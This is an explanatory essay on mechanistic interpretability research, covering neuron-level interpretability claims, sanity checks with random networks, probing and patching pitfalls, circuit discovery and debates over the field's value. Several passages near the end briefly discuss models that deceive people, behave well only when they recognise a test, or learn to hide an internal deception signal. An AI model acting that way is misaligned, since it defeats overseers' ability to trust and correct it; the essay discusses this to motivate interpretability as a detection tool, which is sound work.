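Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the standard for a single meaning was too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "do it yourself" neuron is hard to classify because it can be described as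 having one job that grew or two jobs with a shared history. The choice changes the percentage of neurons counted as having a single meaning.

Readers also compared the 90% with 1.7%, the share of neurons that a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz warned in his newsletter, thezvi, that the two figures are not directly comparable. One reason is that they come from different networks; the 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL. Cammarata has since gone back to that network, and the Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 neurons sampled at random from its 307,200.

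That removes the difference between networks, but the standards still differ. In 2023 a language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict the neuron's activation word by word. For the 1.7% of neurons that passed, these predictions accounted for at least about half of the variation. If a person can see that a neuron responds to legal language but can't predict how strongly it will respond to each word, the neuron would pass the 2026 standard but fail the 2023 one.

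### Predicting a neuron from its description

In November 2026 Cammarata and four colleagues published a companion paper that relies less on judgments about what counts as a single meaning. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called a router selects a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word).

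They first tested how many activations the model needs by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. However, the model could have become much worse at an uncommon skill without its average loss rising much.

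To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the cases where it works in the same way into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that mattered far more than the others. One neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

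AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested what another model could do with it:

- It could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Guessing would give 50% if the two kinds were equally common. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a description as vague as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most of it.
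- It could simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron and substituted the simulated activations, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.
- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are much harder to pass with a vague or mistaken description, and they are close to the tests Craver and Lindsay recommend. But the simulation test covers only strong activations, so it is a weaker standard than predicting everything a neuron does.

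### The test of 23 models

All the sparsity figures in the companion paper come from one model. Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by an anonymous account on the forum LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 openly available models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token.

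In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
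| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number matters more than the share to someone who wants to follow a single prediction, because a person can't read 286,000 descriptions. Part of the increase may come from how inneratom-ai set the limit, which was a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so the same percentage allows them a smaller absolute rise and is a stricter test.

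The companion paper's figure also looks less impressive when all active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%, but they left another expert, which the model uses for every token, untouched. If that expert is included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

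The router may also explain some of the apparent clarity. If it sends an expert only tokens of one kind, any neuron in that expert will seem to have a narrow meaning. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, and its router depends much less on what the token is.

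None of these results contradicts the claim that a typical neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. A model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time even if each had a perfectly clear meaning.

### From readable neurons to a readable network

Nanda also doubts that researchers can guarantee that they have the complete picture, an objection that would stand even if every neuron had a clear label. In the Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a harmless meaning alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. Superposition would make this problem worse, but the problem would exist without it. Each transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied has a very simple function, but nobody can understand Donkey Kong from a list of those functions.

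Cammarata expects the whole to become easier to explain as researchers explain more of the parts, as in a crossword, where each answer limits the remaining ones. He used to think of neurons mainly as names for things, but in a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he compares them to control flow, the part of a program that decides which instructions run next. Describing a neuron this way requires studying circuits, because researchers have to say what it lets through to the rest of the network. Cammarata calls the idea that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

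Besides neurons, a language model has attention heads and a residual stream, which is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technical chief, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need different tools for each of the three.

### A global workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Anthropic published a paper that identified a structure not visible in any single neuron. The paper draws on global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of consciousness. The theory holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic and specialised, but that a small part of the information at any moment becomes available to the whole system, so that a person can report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

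In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues argue that language models have something with a similar function. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that they found it with a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The tool measures how much a small change in the activations x would change the model's later output, and averages this over many contexts. In simplified form, the strength of a word w is

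strength of w = [average of ∂(later score of w)/∂x] · x

The expression in brackets is a list of rates, one for each activation. If raising an activation by 0.1 typically raises the later score of "France" by 0.2, its rate for "France" is 2. This method selects directions by their effect on the output, whereas a sparse autoencoder selects them by how well they reconstruct the activations. Together, the directions make up what the paper calls the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers.

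Some of the resemblance to the brain's workspace comes from the method. A tool that searches for words the model is about to produce will naturally find contents the model can report. The more informative finding is that other processes use the same contents. The summary *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)* gives the example of "France". Once this concept is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

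Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the workspace theory that inspired much of the paper, and Anthropic invited them to comment on it. They discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and some of the later experiments were partly a response to their questions. They therefore had more influence than ordinary reviewers would have, but they were not outside judges. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model and concluded that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

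The researchers also prevented Claude from using its J-space. Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation fluently and recall simple facts, but it lost what the summary calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". The J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than the model's other representations, so the loss probably did not come simply from removing a large amount of activity. As with the chip, though, removing a part can disrupt functions that the part did not perform. The France example is stronger evidence because it follows one piece of information into several uses.

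## 2022 to 2026: when an experiment on a network fails to reveal its mechanism

Experiments other than ablation can also mislead researchers by appearing to succeed. One way to check a result is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. If researchers find a mechanism there too, the analysis is poor evidence for one in the trained network.

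### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small volumes and tested each one for activity related to the photographs. Sixteen volumes passed the test. Each test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, so about eight would pass by luck on average. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none passed.

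*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many ways of analysing networks produce similar false findings, and that this correction is often not enough to remove them. One of its experiments uses probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. The probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of the language model BERT on 1,000 sentences. At every layer they did much better than guessing. The experimenters then gave BERT new random weights 100 times, trained probes on each version, and calculated

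p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of the 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine match it, p is 10/101, or about 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. This test could not distinguish the trained BERT from the random versions at any layer. A random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and a word like "awful" reveals a lot about a review.

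The same control can distinguish what a network's layers add from what was already in their input. Probes can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations. In a small Pythia model, the input embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random ones. Training had therefore produced a map, but much of it was already in the embeddings before the layers processed them.

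In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked words activated that feature. Descriptions of features from trained and random networks often scored about equally well, especially in the larger models.

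Heap and colleagues also replaced the input for every word with fresh noise, so that the network never received the same word in the same form twice. The descriptions then did little better than chance. This suggests that the features of the random networks were real regularities in the text, which the random layers had preserved.

A different measure did separate the networks. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on word i, the entropy of the feature is

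entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A feature that responds only to "security" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, the average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random networks, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found something in a trained network, not that they find nothing there.

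*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations, each made by adding together about 20 features from a set of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some features were common and others very rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance in these activations, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth found 43%.

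They then tested autoencoders on real language models, holding some of the autoencoder's weights at or near their random starting values. These versions scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on how easy their features were to describe (0.87 against 0.90) and on how precisely the features could be used to edit the model (0.73 against 0.72). Some learning was still possible, since in one version each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. But if fully training the directions barely changes the scores, the scores can't show that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

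### Information a network holds but does not use

A probe can decode information from a trained network better than every random control, even when that information plays no part in the network's behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the same happens in brains. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

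In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the information that probes find in its activations. They trained a probe for a property, removed the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could do better than always giving the most common answer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

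When the researchers removed information about parts of speech from BERT, its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%, so most of the damage came from losing that information. But BERT predicted words just as well after they removed information about phrase boundaries, even though a probe had found that information in the network. The probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer.

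The method removes only information that a weighted sum can extract, so the phrase boundaries might have remained in BERT in a more complicated form. Deleting the part of speech also deletes anything closely correlated with it, which may be what BERT actually used. Still, a probe's accuracy alone would not have indicated that one property mattered so much more than the other.

### Functions in the wrong place

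Interventions can also lead researchers to the wrong part of a network. In activation patching, researchers run a network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes to match. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that this method can mislead researchers when they patch a direction across several neurons.

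A simple network with three hidden neurons copies its input to its output. The first neuron copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output strongly but is always at zero. The third alone carries the input to the output.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Input 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
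| Input 2, after patching | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose a researcher patches the direction along which neurons 1 and 2 rise together. The average of the two neurons is 1 for the input 2 and 3 for the input 6, so patching the value for 6 into a run on 2 adds 2 to each neuron. The output becomes what it would be for the input 6. The researcher could easily conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, although the network never uses it. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from neuron 1, which has no effect on the output, and uses it to activate neuron 2, which is normally inactive.

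Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small, on a task that involves choosing between two names. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the technical definition of an illusion was too broad, because some good explanations also meet it. They also argued that the examples from real models resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and tested the directions. Either way, the table gives a reason to check that the parts of a patched direction are active in ordinary use and affect the output.

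In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues made an influential attempt to find where language models recall facts. They gave models prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the activations for "Space Needle" so that the models no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations at one place at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers often brought the answer back, so they concluded that these layers play a central part in recalling facts. Editing the weights in those layers made the models give a new answer, which seemed to confirm the conclusion.

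In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether facts were easiest to edit where this method located them. They edited facts at different layers of the model GPT-J and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. With the editing method that Meng's team had used, the choice of layer alone accounted for about 95% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result barely raised that figure, and edits often worked at layers where tracing had found little.

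An edit can therefore succeed without changing the layers that store the original fact, because a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing may still correctly show how a fact passes through the model, but researchers can't use a successful edit to confirm where the fact is stored unless they also show that edits elsewhere fail.

### Compensation in birds and language models

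Neuroscientists have long known that two ways of disabling the same tissue can lead to opposite conclusions. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues studied Nif, a region of the zebra finch's brain that sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song. When they silenced Nif temporarily, the birds' songs broke down at once. When they destroyed it, the songs also broke down but recovered within days.

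The recovery showed that Nif is not essential for producing a learned song, although temporary silencing alone would have suggested that it is. Silencing Nif had deprived HVC of its usual input and disrupted its activity, and the song returned as HVC's activity returned to normal. The first experiment had therefore measured the effect of this disruption as well as any contribution from Nif.

Language models can compensate too, as GPT-2's backup heads did when Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found this self-repair in several families of language models, on ordinary text rather than sentences built for one task. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and it sometimes overshot the original effect.

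Part of the repair comes from rescaling and doesn't require other heads to compensate. Before these models produce scores for the next word, they divide their activations by a measure of the activations' overall size. Suppose the support for an answer adds up to 10, of which one head supplies 4, and the overall size is also 10. The score is 10/10, or 1. Removing the head leaves a support of 6, but if the overall size falls to 9, the score is 6/9, or about 0.67, instead of the 0.6 it would be if the size stayed at 10. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling could repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

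Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance, as it did in the finch. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers a combination of activations they never received in training, and they may fail for that reason. Replacing the output with its average over similar inputs, as Wang and colleagues did, makes such failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Many circuits for one small network

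Some networks have two mechanisms for the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which the input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher sets one part to zero, the other still gives the right output. The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. A alone, B alone, and both together all pass this test. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

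Different interventions identify the circuit. With the input at 0, the researcher sets A to 1, and the output changes to 1. If the circuit were B alone, the output would have stayed at 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves the circuit that contains both. In a large network, unlike this one, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

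In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations could fit the same network. They trained networks on logical tasks, keeping them small enough to list and test every possible circuit. In one network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, they found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, they found more than 500 valid ways to describe each circuit as a set of logical operations, such as "and" and "or".

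Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms instead of circuits. They wrote down candidate algorithms for the task and searched the network for places whose activations matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. More than one algorithm matched perfectly, and one algorithm could match several different places, so the method did not narrow the explanation to one mechanism.

Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, and a biologist would not be surprised that several subsets of a working system are enough to keep it working. The variety of descriptions is more worrying, because two of them can disagree about what the same part does. *The Clock and the Pizza* is a less extreme example, because its rival accounts of how a network adds made different predictions that researchers could test. Large models have the same difficulty. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns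 that researchers can get several distinct circuits for one behaviour of a language model, depending on how they analyse it.

Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets them change it, rather than seek a single right one. They would then have to say which predictions and changes they care about, because explanations that agree on one set of inputs may disagree on another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends publishing all the explanations that fit, instead of just the one the method happened to return.

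### How hard it is to find a circuit

Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit only because their networks were tiny. A network with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, any of which might be the circuit. Twenty parts have 1,048,576 subsets, which a computer testing a million per second could check in about a second. A hundred parts have about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and the same computer would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, nearly three million times the age of the universe. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, not counting its neurons.

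A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions can still be easy if there is a shortcut. A hundred numbered cards have far more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible orders, yet anyone can sort them without trying each one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied whether such shortcuts exist for finding circuits in ordinary layered networks.

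One of their questions is whether some set of at most k neurons can reproduce the network's output for a given input when the researcher removes all the others. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that always answered it correctly would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. They proved similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose ablation or patching changes the output. Finding a circuit that works on every input is also hard.

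Researchers do not generally remove the difficulty by looking only for small circuits or only in networks with few layers. Many of the questions also have no fast method that always comes close to the best answer. Adolfi and van Rooij had already argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023) that this kind of hardness would remain even if researchers overcame every other obstacle to studying a system.

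Some weaker questions are easy to answer. Suppose a researcher wants a working circuit that contains at least one necessary neuron, even if others in it are unnecessary. The full network works and an empty one doesn't, so the researcher removes half the neurons and tests what is left. If it still works, the researcher removes more, and if it fails, the researcher puts some back. With 100 neurons, about seven tests are enough to find a circuit and show that it works but fails when one particular neuron is removed. This circuit may be much larger than the smallest one that works. It is also easy to find neurons that are active for every example in one group and for none in another.

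The proofs concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works on every possible network, but trained networks may be much easier. Engineers often solve very large instances of other NP-hard problems, such as scheduling, because the instances that arise in practice have a helpful structure. Circuit research depends on what Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit hypothesis, that networks may carry out their skills through small circuits. If that is true, and the circuits have recognisable forms, researchers may find them without trying every possibility. Still, no fast search can guarantee in general that it has found the smallest circuit, so researchers need separate evidence for each circuit they report.

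### Standards borrowed from neuroscience

Several groups have tried to say what that evidence should be. In 2024 Martina Vilas and colleagues pointed out that cognitive neuroscientists had already faced many of the criticisms now aimed at interpretability. They proposed that an explanation should connect a network's behaviour, the algorithm it follows and the parts that carry it out, and should pass several complementary tests. For example, a probe might suggest what information is present, and an intervention could then test whether the network uses it.

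Zhonghao He and colleagues made a related proposal in the same year. They sorted the tools of neuroscience and interpretability by Marr's three levels and argued that brains and networks both need study at all three. The three levels would help a researcher notice that a list of important heads lacks an algorithm, but they would not be enough for choosing among Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits, because they all compute the same function and their descriptions already include algorithms and parts.

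*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a 2025 position paper by Iwan Williams and colleagues, argues that some of the confusion is about concepts. Researchers who say that a network "represents" a property may mean only that a probe can read it. Philosophers have studied for decades what else representation requires, such as the rest of the system using the information and the system being able to get it wrong. Clearer concepts would help researchers decide which experiments they need to test a claim.

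Hu and colleagues turn these lessons into five principles and warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it. They want researchers to treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis, to distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, and to distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. Researchers should then work out how the parts' roles depend on one another, and finally look for what stays the same across conditions and networks.

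They illustrate the fourth principle with an experiment on mice that had to remember which way to move after a delay. Cells on both sides of the front of the brain were active during the delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Silencing one side alone would have shown only that the memory was robust. Comparing the two interventions showed that either side could hold the plan and restore it to the other.

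### Five principles and one circuit

Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John" is a good case for these principles because they ran so many experiments on it. In their account, S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated, and name-mover heads copy the other name.

The measurements depend on the method. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside their circuit with averages. Setting those outputs to zero instead might have changed how much of the preference for "Mary" survived. Their choice of attention heads as the circuit's parts is also still a hypothesis, since some of the computation may happen in the model's ordinary neurons or in features spread over several heads.

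Wang and colleagues found better evidence that the model uses the information about the repeated name. When they replaced the signals from the S-inhibition heads, the name-mover heads changed where they attended. A probe that found the repeated name in the activations could not have shown that the model uses it.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the name-mover heads copy names by calculating what the heads would write if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the heads' top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Ablating the name-mover heads barely reduced the preference for "Mary", which on its own would suggest that they hardly matter, but the ablation tested only whether the model could do the task without them.

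How the roles fit together is less certain. Ablating the name-mover heads makes the backup heads start to copy, but it does not show what triggers them. The name-mover heads' output may normally suppress this copying, or the rescaling of the activations may strengthen copying the backup heads were already doing. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could ablate the name-mover heads while fixing the scale at its original value, and then restore the name-mover heads' output to the backup heads alone.

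In 2024 Jack Merullo and colleagues tested how far the circuit generalises. They found a similar one in a larger model, GPT-2 medium, and about 78% of that circuit's heads also belonged to the circuit for a different task, naming the colour of an object in a list. A head that takes part in both tasks probably does something more general than moving people's names, just as the "Donkey Kong transistors" were not specific to that game. At this point, Hu and colleagues would have researchers return to the first principle and ask whether "name mover" is still the right description and whether the head is still the right part.

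## 2020 to 2026: understanding as a goal, or usefulness as the test

Testing a circuit further takes time that researchers could spend on other work. Some researchers think the effort is justified because nobody can rely on a powerful network without understanding how all of it works. Others would judge interpretability by what people can do with the results, and would drop a complicated method whenever a simpler one works as well.

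### The case for explaining whole networks

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety depends on understanding a network as a whole. In outline, they reason as follows:

1. People who use a network where mistakes are dangerous need to know how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. Testing cannot tell them this, because there are far too many possible inputs.
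3. Methods that explain one output at a time, for example by highlighting the part of a picture that mattered most, do not show how the network will treat a new kind of input.
4. Researchers therefore need to find out how the network's parts work together, much as biologists study an organism.

A calculation supports the second step. If a network fails on one input in a million, testing it on 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of revealing a failure.

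Their main example is CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with text. Sticking a label that read "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary tests had not revealed this weakness, and highlighting the label would not have explained it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knew about these neurons could have predicted that other labels would fool CLIP too.

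However, the example supports only a weaker version of the argument, because researchers explained the failure in terms of one group of neurons without explaining most of CLIP. Kästner and Crook accept that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough, but they give no general rule for how much a safety inspector would need to know.

They also consider the objection that biology is a poor model to follow, because neuroscientists still cannot explain the brain after decades of work. They answer that researchers have full access to a network and can choose to build networks that are easier to study. Another objection is that companies build networks faster than anyone can explain them, and they reply that findings about one network may carry over to others. They add that a requirement that takes a long time to meet could be useful, because governments and voters would have time to react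 before companies used a network dangerously.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He thinks this leaves little time to learn how to interpret them. He worries most about models that deceive people, because investigators cannot trust how such models behave. He compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. Looking inside a model might reveal deception that isn't apparent from its answers.

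Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan that would find a wide range of problems in a model, and expected developing it to take five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Published results are still well short of that. In 2026 Barez and colleagues described a gap between what networks can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warned that it could widen as networks grow.

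It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal. Researchers can't calculate what share of a model's problems a method detects unless they know how many problems the model has. They can plant problems and count how many the method finds, but planted problems may be easier to find than unintended ones.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends full understanding for other reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect everything, which often exposes several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that engineers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

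Gao admits that researchers are far from this aim. One of his measures requires them to replace a network's activations with ones simulated from written descriptions, without making the network perform worse. Tigges and colleagues tried something similar in their study of neurons, but only for strong activations. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of. He takes this as a reason to work through increasingly strict measures.

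One reader of Gao's essay doubted that his aim makes sense. A network learns more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. To be certain of the answer to even one question, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change it. Self-repair, in which other attention heads take over from an ablated one, makes this hard in practice. If Gao would settle for better-supported answers instead of certain ones, the reader saw little difference between his ambition and the more practical approach he argued against.

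Another reader gave a reason to keep understanding as a goal. If engineers find an internal signal of deception and train a model until the signal disappears, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to deceive them without producing the signal. Engineers who understood what caused the deception would have a better chance of telling which had happened.

### Do people need explanations at all?

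In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that people mostly want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination. When they treat a lack of interpretability as the problem, they overlook other solutions. For example, an employer who wants to know whether a hiring program discriminates can compare its decisions about similar men and women and look for bias in the training data.

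Krishnan's argument is a good one for aims that people can check from outside the model. It works less well for Amodei's worry, because a model that recognises a test could behave well during it and badly afterwards. The argument is still useful because it means that people who call for interpretability have to name their purpose and show that nothing easier would serve it.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic explanation is achievable. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. They point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. An explanation that a person could grasp would therefore have to compress the model by a factor of a billion. They argue that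 if this were possible, nobody would have needed such a large model.

The argument counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it does not rule out a short explanation of one thing, such as how Claude gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Hendrycks and Hiscott add, however, that short explanations leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that covers only typical inputs would do little to help a safety inspector.

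They also think the field has had long enough to prove itself. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an input that matter most, but in one test they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random ones. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handle multiple-choice questions. Those parts explained the behaviour less well when the team slightly changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

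In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to a similar charge, that interpretability has brought no benefits, with cases in which it led to better networks. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used pictures of what an image network had learned to design a better one. Later, researchers noticed that some vision transformers were using plain patches of background as scratch space for other calculations. They gave the networks a few extra inputs for this purpose, called registers, and the networks improved. Like Watt when he repaired the steam engine, they removed a particular waste without explaining the whole machine. These cases refute the charge, but they give little support to the hope for complete explanations.

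Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns across many neurons. Their preferred method, representation engineering, finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then amplifies or suppresses it. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so their disagreement with interpretability researchers is partly about which level to study. It is also partly about terminology, since Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability.

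### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Several teams have compared sparse autoencoders with methods that do the same job using less computation. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. They hoped a detector built from a few meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of all the activations.

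The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team then trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

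One task is a narrow basis for such a decision, but other results pointed the same way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, including under conditions where they expected the autoencoders to have an advantage, such as few training examples or wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a stronger method for comparison.

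Engineers also want to change what a model does. To steer a model with a feature, they add the feature's direction d to the activations x:

x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text turns into nonsense. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares this method with others. Each method had to make a model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the request (r) and for fluency (f). The total was the harmonic mean:

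score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any of the three is 0, the score is also 0. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. A fluent essay about the bridge with no recipe scores 0, while an answer that mentions the bridge, partly follows the request and reads well scores 3/(½ + 1 + ½), or 1.5.

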